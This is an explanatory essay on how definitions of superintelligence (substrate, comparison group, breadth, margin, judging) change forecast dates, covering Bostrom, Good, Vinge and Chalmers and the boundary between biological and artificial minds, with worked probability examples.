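# Defining superintelligence for forecasts: whether enhanced humans count, and how the definition changes the date

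## What is being forecast when someone gives a date for superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AI companies, academics and forecasting groups give dates for its arrival that range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about technology and partly because they use the word differently, so two people who give different dates may be predicting different events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term so broadly that a biological mind could in principle qualify, but most people who forecast superintelligence today mean machines.

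Many forecasts are for a nearer event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an artificial system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Exact definitions differ. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites a 1997 definition that required systems to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median human's ability on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

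Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superintelligence in an artificial system, which excludes humans, enhanced or not. It must also be general. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in a single domain. There is little agreement beyond that, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) notes that ASI has no universally agreed technical threshold.

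### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date of an event. It is easiest to picture as a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can never fall, but it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI progress, has a compact way of writing the date itself. Let $x(t)$ be AI capability at time $t$, and let $y$ be a threshold. The arrival date is the first moment at which capability reaches the threshold:

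$$T(y) = \inf\{t \geq 0 : x(t) \geq y\}$$

Nobody knows how $x(t)$ will develop, so $T(y)$ is uncertain, and the timeline is the curve $F(t) = P(T(y) \leq t)$. Its median is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Changing the threshold $y$ changes the date, even if beliefs about $x(t)$ stay the same.

A forecaster's median year need not be the year they consider most likely. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland depict something like their most likely course of events, but their medians are later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an "intelligence explosion" was 2027, while his median had moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s, so reading the year in the title as the team's median gives a date that is too early.

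A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else holds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post urges companies to slow down. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to put a probability on the condition $C$:

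$$P(E) = P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Someone who accepts a 60% forecast for 2027 conditional on no slowdown, but sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would delay superintelligence past that year, should report 40%.

Medians shift in the same way. *Recursive Criticality* cites a panel of 205 experts whose conditional median for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Suppose the condition is that AGI arrives before 2100, and a forecaster who accepts these conditional probabilities thinks that is 80% likely. The forecaster's unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is then 40% (80% of 50%). Their unconditional median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, or about 2057 when interpolating linearly between the published dates.

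Forecasters also differ over which moment they are dating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds other possible moments, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A careful survey therefore has to specify whether respondents should date the event or its feasibility, and whether they should assume that no catastrophe comes first.

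Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pool the predictions of many people, use resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. These rules replace a broad idea with something an outsider can check. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' dates too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach than the broad idea behind it. That seems right as a tendency, but a narrow rule that includes one unusually hard task could instead make the date later.

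### Five choices inside a definition

Any definition of superintelligence specifies, intentionally or not, who may qualify, whom they must surpass, on which tasks, by how much, and who judges.

Definitions of superintelligence can differ on substrate, the physical material a mind runs on. An any-intellect definition counts both biological and artificial minds, while an artificial-only definition excludes biological ones. The broader definition can't give a later date, because it is met as soon as either kind of superintelligence arrives. It gives an earlier date only to the extent that a biological superintelligence might arrive first.

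The comparison group is the set of humans a candidate must surpass, and published definitions of it differ widely. Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind has argued that current models already beat the average person at most non-physical tasks but fall short of world experts, according to Storyboard18's *AI surpasses human ability in many areas, says Google DeepMind's Jeff Dean*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, in an essay quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. For ASI, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the comparison group as the best humans, while Genewein and colleagues set it as large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

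Breadth is the range of tasks on which the candidate must win. Suppose AI first wins at each task $i$ on its own date $T_i$. If the definition requires every task, superintelligence arrives on the date of the last one, $\max_i T_i$, so a single difficult task can delay it. If the definition requires most tasks, superintelligence arrives once AI wins at just over half of them. "Virtually all" gives a date between these two.

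The margin is how far the candidate must surpass the comparison group. "Greatly exceeds" demands more than "exceeds", but there is no agreed unit for the difference, and the choice of threshold can add decades to the wait. *Recursive Criticality* places AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80 on a capability scale. In its baseline, where AI does not speed up its own development, ASI takes four times as long to reach as AGI, counting from 2026. If AGI arrived in 2050, after 24 years, ASI would arrive in 2122, after 96. Both thresholds were stipulated to tell different patterns of progress apart, so 2122 is not a prediction.

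Someone must judge whether a system has met the definition. Outsiders may have no access to the system, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can verify the broad real-world abilities that matter most. Public claims by companies are weak evidence. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", citing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed a proof with the help of Claude, the company's AI model, but that other mathematicians were still checking it.

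A judge also has to decide how much help the candidate may have. One commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also answer the Stone Age, since people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since no person alone in a room could do it. The answer for an AI system can vary in the same way, depending on the tools, colleagues and time it is allowed.

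### Identical beliefs, different medians

One of these choices can change a headline date, as an example with invented numbers shows. Anna and Ben agree about everything in AI. Both give a 30% chance that a system better than the best individual human at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives in 2030, a 25% chance that it arrives in 2035, a 20% chance that it arrives in 2045, and a 25% chance that it never arrives. Both also think that going from there to a system better than all of humanity working together takes 2 years if AI speeds up its own development and 20 years if it does not. They consider the two cases equally likely, whenever the first system arrives.

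| By the end of | Better than the best individual | Better than all of humanity together |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 0% |
| 2035 | 55% | 15% |
| 2040 | 55% | 27.5% |
| 2045 | 75% | 27.5% |
| 2050 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 2055 | 75% | 65% |
| 2065 | 75% | 75% |

Anna uses "superintelligence" for the first event and reports a median of 2035. Ben uses it for the second and reports 2050, even though he and Anna agree about the evidence.

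Anna and Ben both think the second step will take either 2 years or 20, so the 15 years between their medians are also not a forecast of how long it will take. But the order of the two curves does not depend on the invented numbers. Anything that outperforms all of humanity also outperforms its best member, so Ben's probability can never be higher than Anna's for the same year.

### Whether a rough term is good enough

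Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that people should stop using the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam, and every version of AGI was far away in the same direction. The best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. As a result, some serious people have announced since April 2025 that AGI is here, while others put it a decade or more away.

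*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems capable of subjective experience, included a question about AGI and defined the term, but several respondents still found it ambiguous. One took "almost all" tasks to mean 99% of US jobs. Another could not tell whether a system had to be capable of matching humans at economically valuable work or had to be doing that work in the economy. A third was unsure whether the question was conditional on digital minds being created. Averaging such answers mixes forecasts of different events, and no later observation can show which forecaster was right.

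There is a reasonable case for leaving the thresholds loose. Genewein and colleagues do not define theirs sharply because they treat intelligence as a continuum, modelled on a formal score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. If systems move up one scale, AGI comes before ASI wherever the two thresholds sit, and one can discuss the route between them without fixing either. Precise thresholds can also go out of date. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, notes that US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed, which officials had to revise six times within a decade.

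The reply works for putting events in order, but it works for dates only when progress is fast compared with the vagueness of the term. On a single smooth scale, the error that a vague threshold adds to a date is roughly the width of the vague region divided by the speed of progress. Mowshowitz expects progress to be very fast. He argues that once AI can take over AI research, systems that can do all digital work will follow quickly. If he is right, Anna and Ben's 2-year case applies, and the choice of comparison group hardly changes the date. If research automation runs into bottlenecks, that choice could change the date by decades.

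Uneven progress weakens the reply further, because AI's abilities then can't be placed on a single scale. Suppose a definition covers ten tasks. If AI masters all ten between 2034 and 2036, "most tasks" and "every task" give dates at most two years apart. If it masters six by 2028, three more by 2040 and the last in 2060, the dates are 32 years apart, even though the forecaster's beliefs about each task are the same under both definitions. Toner likewise argues that if AI's abilities had risen together, from preschooler to high-school student to PhD graduate, it might have met all the competing definitions of AGI at about the same time.

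The evidence so far favours the view that AI abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe a test that adapts the standard psychological model of human cognition to AI and scores systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with critical deficits in basic areas such as long-term memory. Those models are no longer the newest, but according to Outlook India's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects even though they can solve advanced mathematics problems.

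Toner thinks "superintelligence" can still serve as a rough pointer, because the range of things it could mean remains far from present systems. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* disputes this, arguing that the word is already too vague to be useful. It predicts that systems will become superintelligent fairly soon in fields where a computer can check the answer, which are a small part of the economy. Wang holds that the gaps keeping models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Those gaps would not delay the date under a definition that tests only reasoning, but if the definition requires better results than humans in every field, the date depends on how long the gaps take to close.

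## How did Bostrom define superintelligence, and what did he leave open?

Bostrom has published two definitions of superintelligence with different criteria. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and gave social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science as examples. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...", as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post from an online group that read the book section by section.

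| Part of the definition | 1998 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Who may qualify | "an intellect" | "any intellect" |
| Comparison group | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| Breadth | "practically every field", with three examples | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Margin | "much smarter" | "greatly exceeds" |

The comparison group changed most. The 1998 definition required a superintelligence to beat the best human brains. The 2014 definition refers only to "humans", which could mean typical people, the most capable individuals or humanity as a whole. A system that greatly exceeds the average adult in nearly every field but only equals the leading specialists would fail the 1998 test, but it would pass the 2014 test if "humans" means typical people. The 2014 wording makes no exception for gifted people, so it seems more natural to require that a system exceed them too. A forecaster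 who uses this definition should still specify the group.

The older wording is also ambiguous, because "the best human brains" could mean the best specialist in each field or a single all-round genius. No one is the best in every field, so outdoing the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy is harder than outdoing one brilliant person at both.

Both versions allow exceptions without saying how many. The phrase "of interest" in the 2014 version also lets a judge ignore some domains, without specifying which. A system that was brilliant at science but poor with people would lack one of the three abilities Bostrom named as examples in 1998. The 2014 version drops those examples, so the system's defenders could argue that social skill is a permitted exception. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, defends a "nonlinear" view of AI, on which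 errors at some tasks do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. Even if that is right, a system with too many weak domains would still fail Bostrom's test, which concerns how widely a system outperforms people.

The margin is equally vague in both versions. However, "cognitive performance" is a little easier to judge than "smarter", because outsiders can observe performance.

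Both definitions leave open what the intellect is made of, so both are any-intellect definitions. In 1998 Bostrom listed a digital computer, a set of networked computers and "cultured cortical tissue", which is brain tissue grown outside a body, as possibilities. The last example shows that he was not thinking only of machines. He did not mention enhanced people, but he ended the list with "or what have you". He also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so a judge needs to test only what the candidate can do.

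### A broad definition with a forecast for machines

The forecast in the 1998 paper is narrower than its definition. Bostrom made a case for "superhuman artificial intelligence" within the first third of the 21st century, and he based it on computer hardware. He began by estimating the brain's processing power from its number of neurons, the synapses (connections) per neuron, the signals per second at each synapse and the bits per signal:

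$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

Bostrom rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and treated it as an upper estimate. His lower estimate, $10^{14}$, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If computing power doubles every $d$ years, the wait for a machine of capacity $C$ is

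$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{1.5 \times 10^{12}}\right)$$

The lower estimate requires about 6 doublings and the upper one about 17, using the unrounded figure. With doubling times of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines. He also offered "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns to imitate it in software. After that, he expected a feedback loop in which human-level AIs would help build better AIs, soon leading to superintelligence.

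Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes a cortex grown from brain tissue, but his forecast covers only computers. Faster computers might help biologists, but the doubling time of chips does not measure progress in growing brain tissue, so it can't be used to estimate when anyone could grow a superintelligent cortex.

This slip does not make his date too early, because an artificial superintelligence would also meet his broader definition. But his argument covers only machines, so a full forecast under that definition would also have to include the chance that a biological superintelligence arrives first, which he did not estimate.

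Bostrom switched terms in the same way in a 2008 postscript. He explained that a "case for" an early date was not his overall view, and that he gave less than a 50% probability to "superintelligence being developed by 2033". Under his own definition, that figure covers cortical tissue as well as machines. But he was clarifying a sentence about artificial intelligence, so he probably meant machines. The figure is therefore not evidence that he had considered the biological routes and found them negligible.

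Bostrom's hardware forecast was more accurate than his guess about software. In 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, above Moravec's estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He also noted that simulating the whole brain in the detail the Blue Brain project planned for part of the cortex would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. That is roughly 100 times his upper estimate, so the required hardware depends heavily on how much biological detail matters.

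By 2014 Bostrom was more cautious about deriving dates from computing power. In *Superintelligence*, he considered rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. Simulating $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed $3.39 \times 10^{16}$. At the pace he gave, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century of progress would reach only the bottom of that range. Engineers could reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, but he could not say whether by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. He concluded that such arguments cannot usefully constrain the date.

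Bostrom is also clearer in the book about which event he means. He usually writes "machine superintelligence" when he means machines, and in the preface he calls a big breakthrough in AI only "somewhat likely" this century.

### Five paths

Bostrom describes five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. On the AI path, programmers build software that can learn, handle uncertainty and form useful concepts. They might start with a "seed AI", a modest system that can improve its own design. If each version is better at designing the next, this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from modest ability to radical superintelligence.

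Whole brain emulation means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its mental functions. A machine would cut a preserved brain into thin slices and scan them, software would turn the images into a model, and a powerful computer would run it. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom thinks the necessary technologies appear attainable by very roughly the middle of the century.

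The biological path improves human brains, mainly through genetics. *SRG 4*, the following week's post, reports the book's claim that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Bostrom thinks brain–computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, because implants carry health risks and would have to improve on the eyes, ears and other channels people already use. Even with a faster connection, the brain's own processing would remain a bottleneck. People also couldn't simply copy thoughts between brains, because each brain represents concepts differently.

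On the path through networks and organisations, groups of people become more capable, for example by communicating better, aligning their incentives, removing bureaucratic failures or pooling information more effectively. *SRG 4* names the internet as a whole as one network that might become superintelligent.

Bostrom argues that having several paths makes eventual success more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the paths would fail for the same reasons. If five paths each had a 20% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 20%. One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that the paths are not independent and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of becoming much more intelligent than anything that exists now.

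According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom expected in 2014 that biological enhancement and brain emulation would both succeed after enough incremental progress, whereas the route to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. A predictable path can still be slow, so this does not mean he expected biology to reach superintelligence first.

### Three forms

A path is a way of creating a superintelligence, and a form is a way in which it surpasses people. *Superintelligence 5*, a later post in the series, summarises the book's three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

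These forms matter for forecasts because they could arrive at different times. In 1998 Bostrom used "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. Once someone had built a human-level AI, faster hardware alone could turn it into a weak superintelligence. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, an eightfold speed-up would take 4.5 years and a thousandfold speed-up 15 years. Bostrom did not specify how much faster the intellect had to be, so his assumptions allow either delay. There is no comparable timetable for a quality superintelligence, because nobody knows how many design improvements it would require.

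In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already distinguished fast minds from better ones. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed was the most important kind of improvement, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The example shows that speed can't supply abilities that a mind lacks. This objection is weaker for a human mind, which can already do science and would do far more of it at high speed. A fast human mind fits the phrase "cognitive performance" in Bostrom's 2014 definition fairly well, but it is less clear that it is "much smarter" in the sense of his 1998 definition.

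Bostrom thinks any form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* explains this by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach because each is better at some tasks, but they all have the same indirect reach because each can eventually build whatever other form a task needs. The choice of form therefore matters less in the long run, though it can still change the date of the first superintelligence, since building the next form takes time.

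### Can an organisation be a superintelligence?

In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. He accepted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, no one can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Yet his 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists organisations as a path to superintelligence and collective superintelligence as one of its forms.

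Part of this conflict disappears if one separates present organisations from future ones. The book claims only that a large system of connected people might become superintelligent. That is compatible with Bostrom's point about performance in 1998, because a company that does badly in many fields today could improve.

His other reason is harder to reconcile with the book. If a company is not an intellect, making it more capable does not make it a superintelligence. The 1998 paper also accepts "an ensemble of networked computers" as a possible superintelligence, so a system made of separate parts can count. Bostrom gives no reason why connected computers could form one intellect but connected people could not. One possible reason is that computers can share information much more fully than people can through speech and writing. But that difference is one of degree, which suggests that a sufficiently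 well-connected organisation could qualify, as the book allows.

There is also disagreement about how far organisations can improve. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies are slow compared with their own staff. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company contributes only through procedures it may have spent months working out. One commenter on that post claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. The commenter concluded that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing.

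Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One asked whether science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The objection seems strong, because discoveries per person could fall as problems get harder, even if groups get better at solving them. The commenter's counts can't show whether this happened.

Whether organisations count as superintelligences could change a forecast drastically. Someone who counts them, and who requires superiority only in tasks that suit large groups, could argue that superintelligence arrived long ago. Bostrom's definition rules that out for existing companies because it requires broad superiority. Genewein and colleagues instead use large groups of experts as the standard an ASI must beat.

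### Machines have the higher ceiling

Bostrom's definitions allow for biological minds, but he expects machines to surpass them in the end. In an article for The Conversation, he wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, "however far enhanced". *Superintelligence 5* gives some of his reasons, including faster components and the ability to copy a digital mind. According to *SRG 4*, most of the five paths probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

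This claim is about how far each kind of mind can go, so it does not settle which kind reaches superintelligence first. If the threshold for superintelligence lies below the biological limit, an enhanced brain could cross it before any machine does, then fall behind machines later. If the threshold lies above that limit, no brain could qualify, even under a definition that allows enhanced humans. Bostrom's phrases "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" are too vague to determine which is true.

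Bostrom argued in The Conversation that enhancing people would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought enhancement would be beneficial on balance, since more competent people would manage the transition.

In the same article, Bostrom said he had no strong opinion about dates, and cited a survey of leading AI researchers that suggested a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. In the survey, human-level meant being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That threshold is far below the 1998 standard for superintelligence, so a reader can't use 2050 as a date for both.

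### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition covers only machines, and it clearly requires them to outperform every individual human. It is stricter than Bostrom's about breadth because it says "all" intellectual activities. Read literally, the definition excludes a machine if even one person remains better at one intellectual activity.

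Good's main argument requires much less than his definition does. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would start an intelligence explosion. A machine that was superhuman at designing machines but poor at poetry could also start one. A forecast of when a machine will meet Good's definition could therefore give too late a date for the explosion.

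Good's restriction to machines was also less firm than it looks. He cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that "perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent". He also imagined builders using DNA, and expected close "biomechanical" teams of people and machines to achieve the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine existed. In 1998 Bostrom instead used whales and dolphins to argue that more brain tissue is not enough by itself, since they have much larger cortices than people but lack human-level language and abstract understanding.

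One commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's definition with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether the argument still worked. If improving people is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people. Another commenter replied that even someone far more gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because a person has limited time and memory. Good's intelligence explosion could still apply to people even if no individual met his requirement for breadth.

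Good's forecast was too early. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also expected little delay after human-level AI. He thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

Vinge forecast a broader event, the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. In 1993 he expected it within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

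Vinge's forecast has the same mismatch as Bostrom's. He based it largely on the trend in computer hardware, which he tied to the first three routes and not to biology. But he did not expect the event to come only from AI, and thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was very likely a much easier way to get there. He suggested that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Under a definition based on such tests that allowed this kind of help, superintelligence would have arrived in the early 1990s.

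The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) looks further ahead. In *The Singularity*, he starts from machines that become more intelligent than people and considers whether each generation would then create a more intelligent one. He thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits of processing, so this sequence could push both speed and intelligence "far beyond human capacity". In a later reply to commentators, he describes superintelligence as intelligence "of far greater than human levels".

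Vinge's event happens as soon as anything is more intelligent than people. On Chalmers's account, that moment may only begin the process that leads to superintelligence, whose date depends on how many further generations it takes and how long each one lasts. The two dates would be close if each generation took a month, but twenty years apart if superintelligence required four more generations of five years each.

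## Where does biological intelligence end and artificial intelligence begin?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers any intellect, so he did not have to separate biological minds from artificial ones. Anyone forecasting artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to, because only an artificial system qualifies. A newborn baby and a chatbot are easy to classify, but a computer model of someone's brain is harder, and so are the living neurons that a company has grown on a chip and trained to play a game.

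The line between biological and artificial intelligence is hard to draw because "artificial" can describe a mind's substrate, its origin or its organisation. A mind is biological in substrate if it runs on living cells and artificial if it runs on chips. It is artificial in origin if people built it and biological if it grew without a designer. It is biological in organisation if its parts work together as a brain's do, whatever they are made of.

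| Mind | Substrate | Origin | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified human | Biological | Biological | Biological |
| Genetically enhanced human | Biological | Mixed: grows naturally, from a genome that people chose or edited | Biological |
| Person with a brain implant | Mostly biological | Mostly biological | Mostly biological |
| Whole brain emulation | Artificial | Mixed: people build it by copying a brain that grew naturally | Biological |
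| Cultured neurons trained to do tasks | Biological | Artificial | Mixed: living neurons without the structure of a whole brain |
| Neural network on chips | Artificial | Artificial | Artificial |

The tests give the most conflicting results for emulations and cultured neurons. A superintelligent emulation would be an ASI by substrate but not by organisation, while a culture of neurons would be one by origin but not by substrate. A genetically enhanced human could be considered artificial only by origin, and the case for that is fairly weak because nobody designs the brain that grows from the chosen genome. If deliberate shaping were enough to make a mind artificial, education would make people partly artificial too.

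A system's organisation can also be more or less biological. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the wiring of a fly's brain as the architecture of an artificial neural network, which then learned to move a simulated fly's body. The network is ordinary software in most respects, but the pattern of its connections evolved in flies.

*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a superhuman intelligence biological if its functional architecture closely resembles the human brain's. It adds that such a mind "does not necessarily have an organic substrate", so emulations and rougher software models of the brain count as biological, along with people who have implants or engineered brains. The essay proposes such minds as a safer alternative to AGI, arguing that they would avoid the problems of aligning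 and controlling an unfamiliar kind of mind.

For that purpose, organisation is a sensible test, since an emulation would inherit human motives from how the brain works, not from the cells themselves. But the essay also allows engineers to enhance an emulation, for example by adding neurons. Each such change makes the emulation less like a natural brain, and the essay gives no point at which it would stop being biological.

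A forecaster who mixes the tests can count the same event twice. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that the first superintelligence arrives by 2050 and is organised like a brain, and emulations account for 6 of those 10 percentage points. She also gives a 50% chance that the first superintelligence arrives by 2050 and runs on chips, which includes the same 6 points. The chance of either kind by 2050 is 54%, not 60%, because the emulations should be counted only once.

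### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Bostrom thinks biological and digital minds have different prospects, which would make the choice of test matter more. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list from *Superintelligence* of ten advantages he expects digital minds to have. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list of six, and expect each advantage to grow as computers improve. Some of these advantages come from the substrate and others from how the mind is organised, so an emulation would have only some of them.

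Speed comes mainly from the substrate. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about 2 billion cycles. In under a second, a brain can perform only about a hundred steps one after another, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. Signals also travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres per second, which limits how large a brain can be. If a signal must be able to cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most

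$$120 \text{ m/s} \times 0.005 \text{ s} = 0.6 \text{ m}$$

across. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system, whose parts can communicate at the speed of light, could meet the same limit at the size of a dwarf planet.

An emulation would run on chips, so it could think faster than the person it copied if the computer were powerful enough. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that running one at normal human speed would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ operations per second. A computer that could run the least demanding emulation at a thousand times human speed would run the most demanding one at a ten-thousandth of human speed.

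Extra processors help only with work that can run in parallel. If a fraction $f$ of a program can do so, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

When $f$ is 95%, a thousand processors make the program about 20 times faster, and adding more makes almost no difference. Sotala points out that extra parallel power could still help a mind consider more things at once, even if it didn't make the mind faster.

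The ability to copy a mind also depends on its substrate. A digital mind exists as data, so a computer can duplicate it exactly, including everything it has learned. A new human starts as a baby and needs two or three decades before doing most kinds of productive work. An emulation would have the full advantage of copying, but a genetically enhanced person would have none of it, however intelligent. Neither would a culture of neurons, because nobody can read everything it has learned and write it into another culture.

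Bostrom expects copies of an AI to work together unusually well because they share a goal. Sotala is less confident about emulations, which might cooperate no better than people do now, since copies of an ambitious person might each want to be in charge.

How easily a mind can be edited depends on both its substrate and its organisation. In Bostrom's example, an experimenter adds neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or makes the existing ones fire more easily, and sees what happens. Software makes such experiments easy to run, but the experimenter still has to know which ones are worth trying. Sotala notes that designers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, whereas an emulation inherits the structure of a brain that scientists may not yet understand. An emulation could compensate by testing changes on thousands or even millions of copies of itself.

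Human working memory holds only four or five items at a time. A computer can store far more, but a faithful emulation of a human brain would presumably keep the human limit until someone redesigned the part of the brain that causes it.

Emulations differ most clearly from other digital minds in how easily they could share experience. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Genewein and colleagues add that identical neural networks can share the changes made to them in training. According to Bostrom, the first emulations could not easily swap memories, because brains do not store them in a standard format. Emulations could transfer the data because they run on computers, but their brain-like organisation would make it hard for another mind to use.

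How a digital mind is organised may also affect how quickly it becomes cheap to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5 a year, and more efficient algorithms contribute the rest. An emulation has less room for algorithmic shortcuts because it has to reproduce what a particular brain does. With hardware gains alone, the $1 billion task would still cost about $39 million after eight years. A slower fall in cost would delay the first emulation that runs fast enough to count as what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence.

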